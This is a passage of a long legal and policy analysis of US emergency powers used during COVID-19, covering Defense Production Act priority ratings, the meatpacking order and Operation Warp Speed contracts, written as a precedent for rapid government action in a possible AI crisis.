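# COVID-19 emergency governance as a precedent for rapid government action on AI

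## Emergency powers in the United States and how they were used in 2020

Emergency powers are legal authorities that officials may use only in a crisis, or more freely in a crisis than at other times. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States government used many of them, along with ordinary spending powers, new legislation, and agency orders that applied to tenants and employers nationwide. Courts let some of these measures stand and struck down others. The pandemic therefore left an unusually full record of what federal officials can do quickly under American law and how judges respond.

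That record matters for artificial intelligence because an AI crisis might also move faster than Congress. A frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) might discover a dangerous capability in a new model, or an AI system might cause a serious incident, and officials might have only weeks to act. They would need to know which existing powers they could use and whether those powers would survive a lawsuit. Whether a power works requires separate evidence, because a measure can survive every lawsuit and achieve very little, or achieve a lot in the months before a court ends it.

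### Borrowed power

The U.S. Constitution gives the president very little emergency power. *Emergency Powers, Real and Imagined* (Goitein, 2020) cites a review of current constitutions that found provisions for emergency rule in at least 178 countries. The U.S. Constitution has no such provision. Its few crisis powers, such as suspending the right to challenge one's detention in court during a rebellion or invasion, appear in the article on Congress. The president can defend the country against sudden attack without waiting for Congress to vote, but almost any emergency power beyond that is disputed.

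Congress delegates nearly all of the president's other emergency powers. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act, Stafford Act, and Public Health* (Elsea, Sykes and Lampe, 2020) describes the president's emergency powers as scattered throughout the U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes. Each statute has its own powers, limits, and trigger, which is usually a formal finding by a particular official. Some statutes require no emergency declaration. President Donald Trump used one of these, a 1952 immigration law, on January 31, 2020, to bar most foreign travelers who had recently been in China.

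The steel seizure case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. et al. v. Sawyer* (1952), is the standard example of the principle that a crisis does not itself create power. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the war effort. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. At the top of the order, Truman cited the national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, but Congress took no action.

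The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge granted them a preliminary injunction, a court order that requires a party to do something or stop doing it while a case is still going on. The same day the court of appeals issued a stay, an order that suspends a rule or a lower court's judgment during litigation, so the government kept the mills. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed on May 3 to hear the case and ruled on June 2 that the seizure was unlawful, by a vote of 6–3 according to Annenberg Classroom. By then the government had held the mills for about eight weeks.

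(A further term, vacatur, comes up constantly in cases about agency rules. A court that vacates a rule wipes it off the books, so that it binds nobody. An injunction leaves the rule in existence and forbids someone to enforce it.)

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to issue the order had to come from a statute or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The case is awkward for anyone planning a fast response because Truman did have statutes available. Two laws, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to seize property under certain conditions, which the government admitted it had not met. It complained that the Act's seizure procedure was too complicated and would have taken too long. Congress had also voted down a proposal in 1947 to let presidents seize plants to stop emergency strikes.

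Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become better known than the majority opinion. He sorted presidential acts by Congress's position on them. A president has the most power when acting with congressional authorization, and a challenger then faces a heavy burden. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight," where Jackson conceded that events are likely to count for more than legal theory. A president has the least power when acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson thought the steel seizure plainly did so, because Congress had already laid down other procedures for such situations. He also suspected that the founders had deliberately left out a general emergency power because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies."

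Even after *Youngstown*, judges rarely second-guess whether an emergency exists. Goitein notes that Congress never defined "national emergency" and that courts have been reluctant to overrule a president who says there is one. Courts are much more willing to ask whether a statute authorizes what the president did. In 2019, for example, a federal district court in California held that the Trump administration had exceeded an emergency military construction law when it diverted defense money to a border wall.

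### The declarations of early 2020

MACPAC's *Federal emergency authorities*, a guide from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, lists three ways to declare a federal emergency. The declarations can be in effect at the same time, and in 2020 the government made all three within six weeks.

Alex Azar, then Secretary of Health and Human Services, made the earliest declaration on January 31, a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. His determination (Azar, 2020) is one sentence long, and he backdated it to January 27. A section 319 declaration lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for as long as the emergency continues. Lee, Lister and colleagues (2021) count five renewals by April 2021 in *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a report for the Congressional Research Service.

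The declaration let Azar waive some of his department's own administrative requirements, including some that applied to its grantees, but not the main Medicare and Medicaid rules for hospitals. Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could authorize tests that had not been through full review, Azar had to make a separate finding under a different statute, which he did on February 4. Another finding, on March 10, gave the makers of tests, drugs and vaccines legal immunity.

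The events after the February finding show that a legal power does not guarantee results. The FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the day of the finding, but by February 8 it was clear that the test was badly flawed. Hospitals, universities and companies wanted to develop their own, but by Goitein's account the next authorization took about three more weeks. Applicants spent dozens of hours on paperwork and had to mail hard copies. On February 29, after the authority had been available for nearly the whole month, the FDA finally let laboratories start using promising tests before they had finished the forms.

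On March 13, six weeks after Azar's declaration, Trump declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The act itself grants almost no powers, but a declaration lets the president use more than 120 provisions of other federal laws, and he must specify which ones he is using. In Proclamation 9994, Trump specified only section 1135 of the Social Security Act (Federal Register 2020).

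Section 1135 allows the waivers for hospitals, but the secretary can use it only when a public health emergency and a presidential emergency are both in effect, according to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Congress had loosened this requirement for telehealth in a spending law earlier that month. Once both emergencies were in effect, Azar eased limits on telemedicine, lifted a 25-bed cap on small rural hospitals, and let nursing homes admit patients who had not first spent three days in a hospital. Over the next five weeks, Trump invoked seven more provisions. According to Lee and colleagues, four concerned the Coast Guard, and the others covered military reservists, customs payments by struggling importers, and advance payments to contractors of the Department of Veterans Affairs.

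These powers were modest compared with what Trump claimed. On April 13 he told reporters that a president's authority is "total" and that he could lift the states' shutdown orders. None of the 120-odd provisions gives a president that power, as Goitein points out, and Congress had passed no other law that did. The next day Trump said the governors would decide. Goitein sharply criticizes his handling of the pandemic, but her reading of the statutes on this point appears sound.

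Also on March 13, Trump declared an emergency under the Stafford Act, the disaster relief law that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) administers. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* found no precedent for making both presidential declarations at once, nationwide, for the same threat. The Stafford Act mainly provides money, and the declaration allowed FEMA to reimburse states, local governments and some nonprofits for at least 75 percent of their eligible emergency costs.

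The legal basis for Trump's Stafford Act declarations was open to question. A governor normally has to request an emergency declaration. Trump issued one without a request, under an exception for matters in which the federal government has "exclusive or preeminent" responsibility, although public health has traditionally belonged to the states. He also invited governors to request "major disaster" declarations, which provide more funding. Goitein puts it at $41.6 billion by mid-2020, compared with $600 million for the emergency declarations. All 50 states obtained a major disaster declaration, which, according to *Disease Outbreak and National Security*, had never happened before for a single event. But the statutory definition of a major disaster covers natural catastrophes such as hurricanes, earthquakes and droughts, plus fires, floods and explosions, and does not list disease. According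 to the Congressional Research Service (2021), a president declared a major disaster over a chlorine barge accident in 1962 under a broader definition, which Congress narrowed in 1988.

Goitein thinks the overreach on the emergency declaration made little practical difference, since governors could have requested one and probably would have. Probably no one would have wanted to sue over the disaster declarations either, since every state had requested the money. In August 2020, Trump stretched the disaster declarations further by using them to put up to $44 billion into supplementary unemployment payments, under a category of aid that normally covers expenses such as funerals and lost belongings.

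### Five ways to act

The powers Azar and Trump drew from these declarations mostly let officials relax the government's own rules and pay for things. They did not require private companies to make ventilators or landlords to keep tenants. For the rest of its response, the government relied largely on other laws and acted in five main ways, which differ in who has to obey and in the consequences of refusing.

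- It bought things. A purchase needs money from Congress and a willing seller, and a company that dislikes the terms can walk away.
- It ordered suppliers to serve it ahead of other customers, using priority ratings under the Defense Production Act. Here the company has no choice about the order, though the government still pays for the goods.
- It shielded companies and health workers from liability. Nobody has to do anything, but people whom a covered product injures lose most of their right to sue.
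- It attached conditions to money. A hospital that takes Medicare payments accepts Medicare's rules with them. The hospital can refuse in principle, though one that depends on Medicare patients may not feel very free to.
- It commanded the general public, or all employers of a certain size, as with the CDC's ban on evictions and the federal workplace rule on vaccination or testing. These orders bound people who had sold the government nothing and taken nothing from it.

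The line between a purchase and a command can be unclear. For example, a vaccination clause in a federal contract is formally a term of purchase, but it may feel much like a command to the contractor's employees.

Commands to the public raise a subtler form of the *Youngstown* problem, because a statute usually exists and the dispute is over how far it reaches. On March 28, 2020, Trump said he might quarantine New York and parts of neighboring states. Federal quarantine power comes from section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. Within the country, it lets officials detain only individuals whom an examination has found to be infected. That power does not extend to a whole state, and by that evening Trump had settled for a travel advisory.

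But section 361 also has a more general clause, which authorizes whatever regulations the government judges "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states. The next sentence lists examples, including inspection, fumigation, disinfection and pest extermination, and ends with "other measures." These examples could simply illustrate a broad power, or they could indicate the kind of measure Congress had in mind. Goitein read them the second way in 2020 when she considered whether the section would support a ban on interstate travel.

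Judges interpreting wording like this may apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress for a power of vast economic or political significance. Under it, a general phrase about necessary measures may authorize fumigating a ship but not reorganizing a large part of the economy, even if both would slow a disease. Defenders of the doctrine see it as a way to keep lawmaking in Congress, which was also Black's concern in 1952. Critics reply that Congress deliberately uses broad words in emergency statutes because it cannot foresee the next emergency, and that nobody can say in advance which questions count as major. The CDC later based its eviction moratorium on those same two sentences of section 361.

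## Defense Production Act priority ratings

Priority ratings have a much clearer statutory basis than the eviction moratorium, which relied on a general phrase about necessary measures. Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act explicitly authorizes the president to require companies to accept rated orders and fill them before unrated ones.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 for the Korean War. The Truman administration found the Act's seizure procedure, which no longer exists, too slow for taking over the steel mills. In *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Congressional Research Service analyst Levin (2025) said the original Act had seven titles, which let presidents requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control credit. Congress let those powers lapse after the war and kept Titles I, III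 and VII.

Title I contains the rating power, along with a broader and vaguer power to "allocate" materials, services and facilities.

Title III authorizes the government to help companies produce more through loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments, subsidies and factory equipment. Before an agency buys or subsidizes anything under it, the president must personally determine that the item is essential to the national defense, that industry would not supply it in time without help, and that the help is the most practical and cost-effective way to get it. Spending more than $50 million under one determination also requires an act of Congress. A president can waive all these requirements during a declared national emergency.

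Title VII contains the definitions and some miscellaneous powers. One power lets the government subpoena information from companies, and the Biden administration later used it to demand reports from frontier AI developers. Another lets competitors coordinate under "voluntary agreements" that the president approves, and gives them a defense against antitrust and contract claims. Trump used this second power in June 2026 to let munitions makers work together, as Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported.

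The definition of "national defense" in Title VII determines the scope of the Act's other powers. It covers military and energy production, homeland security (which Congress added in 2009), critical infrastructure, and emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. A vaccine for civilians fits fairly easily under emergency preparedness.

### A rated order for filters

Suppose a vaccine maker in the autumn of 2020 has a federal contract for doses. It needs sterile filters, and the only suitable supplier has a backlog of several months.

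An official must first find that the program serves the national defense. Executive Order 13603, which President Barack Obama issued in 2012, requires this finding to be in writing. The Secretary of Defense makes it for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for nearly everything else, including a pandemic response. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a second finding that the material is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute's text ties this second finding to controlling the general distribution of a material, which is a bigger step than rating one contract.

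Obama's executive order divided the Title I power among six cabinet secretaries by type of resource, so the president does not sign each priority-rated order. Health and Human Services handles health resources, and Commerce handles whatever the other five do not, including most industrial goods. Each department has its own regulations, and the vaccine program used those of both Health and Human Services and Commerce.

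The agency then puts a rating on its contract with the vaccine maker. A valid rated order must include the rating, a required delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulations. There are two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated orders.

For the priority rating on the vaccine contract to cover the filters, the vaccine maker must put the same rating on its order for them. The filter company must then put it on its order for membrane material if it needs more. DVIDS's *Defense Production Act is shot in the arm for Warp Speed’s mission*, a Defense Department article from December 2020, describes how this worked in practice. Navy Captain Brian Durant, who led manufacturing for the vaccine program, trained companies to pass the rules on to their vendors. He described tracing the supply chain from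 the vaccine down to the maker of a custom screw for a machine in the plant, and he often had to explain the law to suppliers himself.

The rating covers only what the vaccine maker needs for U.S. government doses. If the company also sells to Europe, it cannot use the rating to get filters for the European doses.

The filter company now has to accept the order, even though it has never dealt with the government. It may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. Willfully refusing the order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

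The regulations do allow some refusals. The filter company may decline an order if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or payment, if the company does not supply the item, or if the buyer makes the same filter itself and is not the government. If the company cannot deliver by the date on the order, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can manage. It may not refuse a rated order because its schedule is full of unrated ones, since the purpose of the rating is to displace them.

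Those customers also have contracts with the filter company, but Section 707 of the Act protects it from their claims for damages. Nobody is liable for damages for an act or failure to act that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A supplier can therefore comply before anyone settles whether the order is legal.

Courts have read section 707 broadly. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the Fifth Circuit, a federal court of appeals, threw out a large verdict that an airline had won over jets delivered late during the Vietnam War. The court held that the defense could cover delays caused by informal government pressure as well as formal ratings. But section 707 only gives companies a defense in court and does not reimburse them. The Supreme Court relied on that limit in *Hercules v. United States*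 (1996), when it refused to make the government repay the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military ordered under the Act, for their settlement with veterans who said it had made them ill.

### What the government ordered

Trump first invoked the Act for the pandemic on March 18, 2020. In Executive Order 13909, he found that protective equipment and ventilators were scarce and critical, and he gave Azar the Title I power over health resources. He signed an order against hoarding on March 23. Neither order included any purchases, and Trump was openly reluctant to go further. *Lest We Forget* (Enger 2025), a law review article very critical of the administration, quotes him telling governors to "try getting it yourselves" and objecting that the United States was not a country based on nationalizing business.

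On March 27 Trump directed Azar to use the Act on General Motors. In April the health department signed a rated contract with the company for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. This is probably the best-known rated order of the pandemic, but it is hard to say how much the rating contributed. General Motors was preparing to build ventilators with Ventec, a small manufacturer, before Trump's directive. An ordinary contract would also have given the company the paying customer it needed.

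The fullest count comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. *Defense Production Act* (2020) identified 43 contracts and agreements between March and September 2020, with an initial value of about $3.9 billion. The figure includes both contracts with priority ratings and projects in which the government paid to expand production, so it overstates how often agencies compelled anyone. Agencies began with ventilators and N95 respirators and had reached ten types of supplies by September.

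Officials told GAO that by then suppliers had delivered nearly all of the roughly 181,000 ventilators and 166.5 million respirators ordered under rated contracts. As a rough comparison, by Enger's account, a bill introduced in Congress early in the pandemic would have required Trump to use the Act to obtain at least 200,000 ventilators and 500 million N95 respirators. The rated contracts covered nearly that many ventilators and about a third as many respirators. In November 2020 GAO still reported shortages of N95 respirators and medical gloves.

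Ratings became more useful once there were vaccines to make. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), on the government's vaccine program, reports that officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. DVIDS also reports 18 but includes companies that made treatments, so the two are probably counting the same ratings. All six vaccine companies in the program had a priority rating. Enger, who thinks the administration largely misused the Act, makes an exception for this program.

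### A place in line

A rating changes which orders a supplier fills first. If the filter factory can make 10,000 filters a month and its customers need 15,000, the rating determines who gets the 10,000.

GAO found that the vaccine program soon ran short of trained staff and of facilities that could handle vaccine manufacturing. One vaccine plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that had typically been ready to ship within a week before the pandemic. Its representatives blamed global demand, and GAO's account does not suggest that another company's rated order caused the delay. The remedies were slower and more expensive than priority ratings. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, officials asked the State Department to speed up visas for foreign technicians, and the government paid makers of vials and needles to expand.

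The ventilator order fits the same pattern because General Motors had factory space and workers to convert, and the government had money to pay for the conversion. A rated order to a company without spare capacity would instead have diverted ventilators from hospitals to the federal stockpile.

Suppliers must fill rated orders first, which can leave other buyers short. Gregory Gillette, the vaccine program's senior counsel, told DVIDS that officials approved a rating only after working through its "second and third order effects" on other companies and products. Some of those effects still occurred. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics, which sold a drug for thyroid eye disease, announced that patients would face a shortage because federal vaccine orders had taken its production slots at a contract manufacturer. In the spring of 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India,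 publicly asked the United States to let vaccine materials out of the country. The White House denied that it had banned exports, but an American supplier with many rated orders may have nothing left to export, which would affect foreign buyers in much the same way as a ban.

These costs are difficult to estimate. GAO recommended that the White House budget office tell agencies how to report their ratings, so that taxpayers could see which contracts had priority ratings. A hospital whose glove shipment was delayed in 2020 could not easily have found out whether a federal order had displaced its own.

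In an AI crisis, a rating could give a federal agency priority for chips, computing capacity, or a security company's engineers. It would be much less useful for making a frontier AI developer stop training a model, because a rating has to attach to an order for goods or services. A huge rated order for computing might crowd out a training run, but that would be an awkward way to stop one. The allocation power in the second half of section 101(a) may be better suited to this, since it lets the president allocate facilities as well as materials. FEMA used that power in April 2020 to hold back exports of certain masks and gloves. Agencies have used it far less than ratings, so there is little case law on its limits.

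### Why so few people sued

The 2020 ratings produced almost no litigation. Any explanation is partly guesswork, because unfiled lawsuits produce no court opinions, but the structure of the Act accounts for much of it.

Most companies with a reason to challenge a priority rating in court had stronger reasons to comply. The filter company is paid its normal price, and section 707 protects it from liability to customers whose orders it delays. If it refused, it would have to pay legal fees and might face a criminal charge, and in 2020 it would also have had to explain publicly why it was holding up a vaccine. The vaccine makers wanted ratings, which Durant compared to "head-of-the-line" privileges, so they had little reason to sue.

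The displaced customers had more to complain about, but section 707 takes away much of their claim against the supplier. They could sue the government instead, but they would have to argue that the president could not reasonably deem an order for medical supplies in a pandemic "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under Justice Jackson's framework from the steel seizure case, the president's power is greatest here because he is acting with congressional authorization. The major questions doctrine would not obviously help the customers either, since Congress expressly authorized this exact kind of order.

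### The meat-processing order

On April 28, 2020, Trump used Title I to try to keep meatpacking plants open. COVID-19 was spreading through the plants, where people work close together, and several large ones had shut. In Executive Order 13917, Trump found that meat and poultry were scarce and critical. He directed the Secretary of Agriculture to take "all appropriate action" under section 101 to keep processors operating, consistent with federal guidance on worker safety.

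Unlike the ventilator order, the meat order had no buyer or delivery date, because the government wanted private plants to keep serving their private customers, not to sell meat to it. A priority rating is poorly suited to that goal. The Department of Agriculture followed up with letters pressing companies to stay open or submit reopening plans, but it did not place rated orders with them.

Enger argues that the order put company profits ahead of workers, many of them from marginalized communities. He also faults the Department of Agriculture and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, for doing little to protect them. He cites emails that ProPublica obtained showing that the meatpacking industry had drafted an executive order to keep plants open. If the industry wanted the order, one plausible motive is that section 707 gives a company under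 federal compulsion a defense when a worker's family sues.

The families did sue. In cases over workers' deaths in Iowa and Texas, Tyson Foods tried to move the lawsuits from state to federal court by arguing that it had kept its plants open at the direction of federal officials. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), as did the Fifth Circuit in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). Both courts found that federal officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not ordered it to keep any particular plant running. Tyson's argument was weaker still in the Iowa case, because the workers had fallen ill before Trump signed the order.

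These rulings decided only which courts would hear the families' claims. They neither decided whether Tyson was liable nor struck down the order. Enger sets out two possible grounds for challenging the order, due process and a lack of statutory authority, but that argument remains largely theoretical. The rulings do suggest what a company would need for protection under the Act. A rated order addressed to it would probably be enough, but a presidential statement that its industry is essential probably would not. An AI company that changed its plans after a phone call from the White House might be in Tyson's position. *Eastern Air Lines* offers some support for a defense based on informal pressure, but McDonnell Douglas could point to military orders it was filling.

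### Too little, or too much

Enger's main complaint is that the government was slow to use the Act in the spring of 2020. He describes nurses who wore garbage bags as gowns and coffee filters as masks, and he thinks earlier use of the Act might have prevented this. Some members of Congress urged Trump to move faster. Past use of the Act gives the complaint some support. After the hurricanes of 2017, FEMA issued 515 rated orders and contracts in about three months, mostly for housing and electrical repairs. The 43 actions GAO counted cover more than six months of a far larger emergency, although many of them were much larger than a power-line contract.

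I think that comparison is limited, because a rated order for N95 respirators in February 2020 would have secured only a share of what factories could already make. Most of the benefit of acting early would probably have come from Title III money and large purchase commitments, which take months to increase the supply of masks.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that presidents now use the Act for almost anything. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention and blames an "ever-expanding definition of national defense." Examples come from both parties. The Biden administration used the Act for infant formula and clean energy technology, and in April 2026 Trump found that natural gas pipelines and storage were essential to national defense. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe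 That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, notes that the Act itself gives renewable energy that status.

Both complaints can be right because they mostly concern different titles of the Act. The critics of 2020 wanted more compulsory orders for a short period. Grabow objects in particular to subsidies for favored industries, which fall under Title III, where the growth has been. Congress put about $952 million into the fund that pays for Title III between fiscal years 2010 and 2019, and at least $4.4 billion between 2020 and 2025. The breadth he objects to would also make the Act available in an AI emergency, since "critical infrastructure" and "homeland security" could easily cover a serious cyberattack by an AI system.

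Most of the Act's provisions will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. Section 2004 of a stopgap law (Congressional Record, 2026) moved the expiry date from September 30. Trump signed the law on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A lapse is possible, since Levin counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least one gap in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, which Congress later covered retroactively.

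A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, is pending in the House. It would extend the Act to September 2031, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April. The bill would also allow priority ratings only during a presidential national emergency, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service says this could restrict the president's discretion. Using ratings in an AI crisis would then usually require a national emergency declaration, which a president can make within hours and which judges rarely question. Trump declared a national emergency five days before he first invoked the Act in March 2020.

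## Operation Warp Speed contracts

Priority ratings helped vaccine companies get filters and vials, but the government bought the vaccines themselves through Operation Warp Speed, a program that the Defense Department and the health department announced on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. Six companies signed contracts in which the government agreed to pay for research and manufacturing or promised to buy the doses. By March 2021 the two departments had committed at least $20 billion, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the vaccine supply and contracts.

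### Doing everything at once

A vaccine company normally finishes most of one stage of development before paying for the next. Two companies told GAO they do this partly to limit their losses, since each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth trying. A company that makes millions of doses before its final trial may have to throw them all away if the vaccine fails.

Operation Warp Speed's companies took the risk of starting large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and the government covered much of the possible loss. Every company that had reached phase 3 trials by January 2021 had started them before finishing phase 1. A phase 1 trial checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 people, while a phase 3 trial can involve thousands. One company took three weeks to review its phase 2 data before moving on, a step it said would normally take about six months.

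Most of these shortcuts put money at risk rather than patients, because all six companies still tested their vaccines on small groups first. A few also put patients at risk. At least half the companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running the animal studies at the same time. One company didn't take the time to find the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might be giving people more than they needed.

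Officials wanted vaccine candidates that had good early data and could enter phase 3 trials between July and November 2020. Manufacturers also had to show they could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials spread their choices across three platforms, or general methods for making vaccines against different diseases. Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions that make human cells produce the coronavirus's spike protein. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi used the protein itself, the only one of the three methods with a long record in licensed vaccines.

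The first production order from each company was for 100 million doses.

| Company | Platform | First production order | When the government paid | First FDA authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion, July 2020 | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion, August 2020 | At milestones along the way | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion, August 2020 | At milestones along the way | February 27, 2021 |
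| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion, July 2020 | At milestones along the way | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion, October 2020 | At milestones along the way | None |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion, July 2020 | At milestones along the way | None |

### Why six

When the Pfizer deal was announced, Azar said that a portfolio of vaccines would "increase the odds" of having at least one that worked, according to Law360's *Pfizer Inks $1.95B Deal To Provide COVID-19 Vaccine Doses*. A rough calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much a portfolio could improve those odds.

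Suppose each of six candidates has a 40 percent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.6^6, or about 5 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. For *n* independent candidates that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In practice, failures tend to be correlated, since two vaccines on the same platform might share a flaw. If each pair always succeeded or failed together, six candidates would be equivalent to only three independent ones, and the chance of at least one success would drop to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

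All six vaccines could also have failed together, because each trained the immune system on the same spike protein. Suppose there was a 20 percent chance that the spike was a bad target, and each vaccine had a 50 percent chance of working if it was a good one. Each candidate still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁶), or about 79 percent. Adding more spike vaccines could never raise it above 80 percent, so a single candidate with a different target might improve the odds more than another ten spike vaccines.

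### What Pfizer risked and what the government risked

Between March and November 2020, the government made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion to develop, manufacture or buy an initial 600 million vaccine doses. The terms varied widely, and Pfizer's were the simplest. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only as they arrived and only after the FDA had authorized or licensed the vaccine.

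If the vaccine had failed its trial, Pfizer would have lost whatever it had spent on research and manufacturing. The government could have ended the agreement at no cost within 30 days of giving notice. If the vaccine had worked but production had run late, the government would have lost time but not paid for missing doses. The government took on financial risk if the vaccine succeeded, because it had fixed the price and quantity in July, before anyone knew whether a rival's vaccine would be cheaper or better.

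The deal gave Pfizer a guaranteed customer and the United States an early claim on doses that other governments also wanted. It also gave the U.S. government the option to buy up to 500 million more doses, according to BioUtah's *Pfizer and BionTech Announce Agreement with U.S. Government* (2020). The U.S. government paid nothing toward developing the vaccine, although BioNTech received development money from the German government.

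Including development funding, Moderna's first 100 million doses cost the government at least $19.55 each, almost exactly Pfizer's price. The August 2020 order had a much lower base price of $12.25 a dose, but it added $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January 2021, a deadline Moderna beat by six weeks. The other $4.30 a dose comes from the $430 million that the health department had awarded Moderna in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work.

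The main difference was who would lose money if a vaccine failed. The Defense Department paid Moderna as it reached milestones, without waiting for authorization. The department could cancel the contract if authorization never came, but it might not have recovered everything it had spent. The other four companies had similar payment terms. If the government ended Janssen's agreement, for example, it owed the company full payment for finished doses not yet delivered and part of the price for unfinished ones.

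The five companies that took development money also agreed to let federal officials into their manufacturing plants to monitor production and spot problems. Pfizer's representatives told GAO that its agreement had no such "person in plant" clause because the company had not accepted government funding under the agreement. Federal officials acknowledged that they had less insight into Pfizer's work as a result.

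This is good evidence that the government can buy visibility into a project, but not that visibility speeds the project up, since the FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine first. A frontier AI developer with plenty of private money would be in Pfizer's position. Officials might badly want to see its work but have little to offer in exchange.

### Other transaction agreements

Pfizer's first deal was an other transaction agreement, a federal agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The authority dates to the 1958 law that created NASA, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began using it in 1989, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021). The Defense Department has since signed such agreements with AI developers.

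Any agency can sign an ordinary contract, but it needs specific permission from Congress to use other transaction agreements, and that permission differs by agency. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) explains that the health department's preparedness office could use them only for advanced research and development. The Defense Department could also use them for prototypes and production. This is one reason the Army signed the manufacturing agreements for a civilian vaccine. Another is that the health department was short of contracting staff.

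The main attraction of an other transaction agreement is freedom from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. The two sides start with what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate terms that an ordinary contract would fix in advance. A company that has never sold to the government may not want to build a special accounting system or give up rights in its inventions, and the agreement can remove both requirements. Some of the rules that can be left out protect the public. The Bayh-Dole Act normally gives the government certain rights in inventions it helps fund, but the Department of Defense's *DOD AstraZeneca Contract W911QY2190001 9Oct2020* (2020), an agreement for an antibody drug, states that the act does not apply.

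The Defense Department can use a prototype agreement only if it meets at least one of four conditions, concerning, for example, cost sharing or the participation of a company that does not usually do defense work. Congress never defined "prototype," but under the department's guide the term covers models, proofs of concept and new defense uses for commercial technology. The Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020) describes the Pfizer project as a "Large Scale Vaccine Manufacturing Demonstration." The project's hundred million doses were a large quantity for a demonstration, but the Army could reply that it was testing whether a new vaccine could be made at that scale, which nobody had done.

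Labeling Pfizer's first 100 million doses a prototype caused a problem in December 2020, when the government wanted more. The law allows a production agreement without new competition only after the company has successfully completed the prototype, and Pfizer had not yet delivered those doses. Officials instead used ordinary procurement contracts to buy another 200 million doses for $4 billion.

They had reason to be careful. In 2018 GAO had upheld Oracle's protest against an Army cloud-computing agreement, partly because the prototype meant to justify it was unfinished. A disappointed competitor is the most likely challenger to an agreement like this, since the company that signed it has no reason to complain and taxpayers usually cannot sue just because they think the government is spending money badly. The Warp Speed agreements could therefore have had legal weaknesses that no court examined.

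### A private manager in the middle

The Army reached agreements with most of the vaccine companies through the Medical CBRN Defense Consortium, a standing group of organizations that develop medical products against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2016 the Army had signed a 20-year umbrella agreement with the consortium, worth up to about $10 billion.

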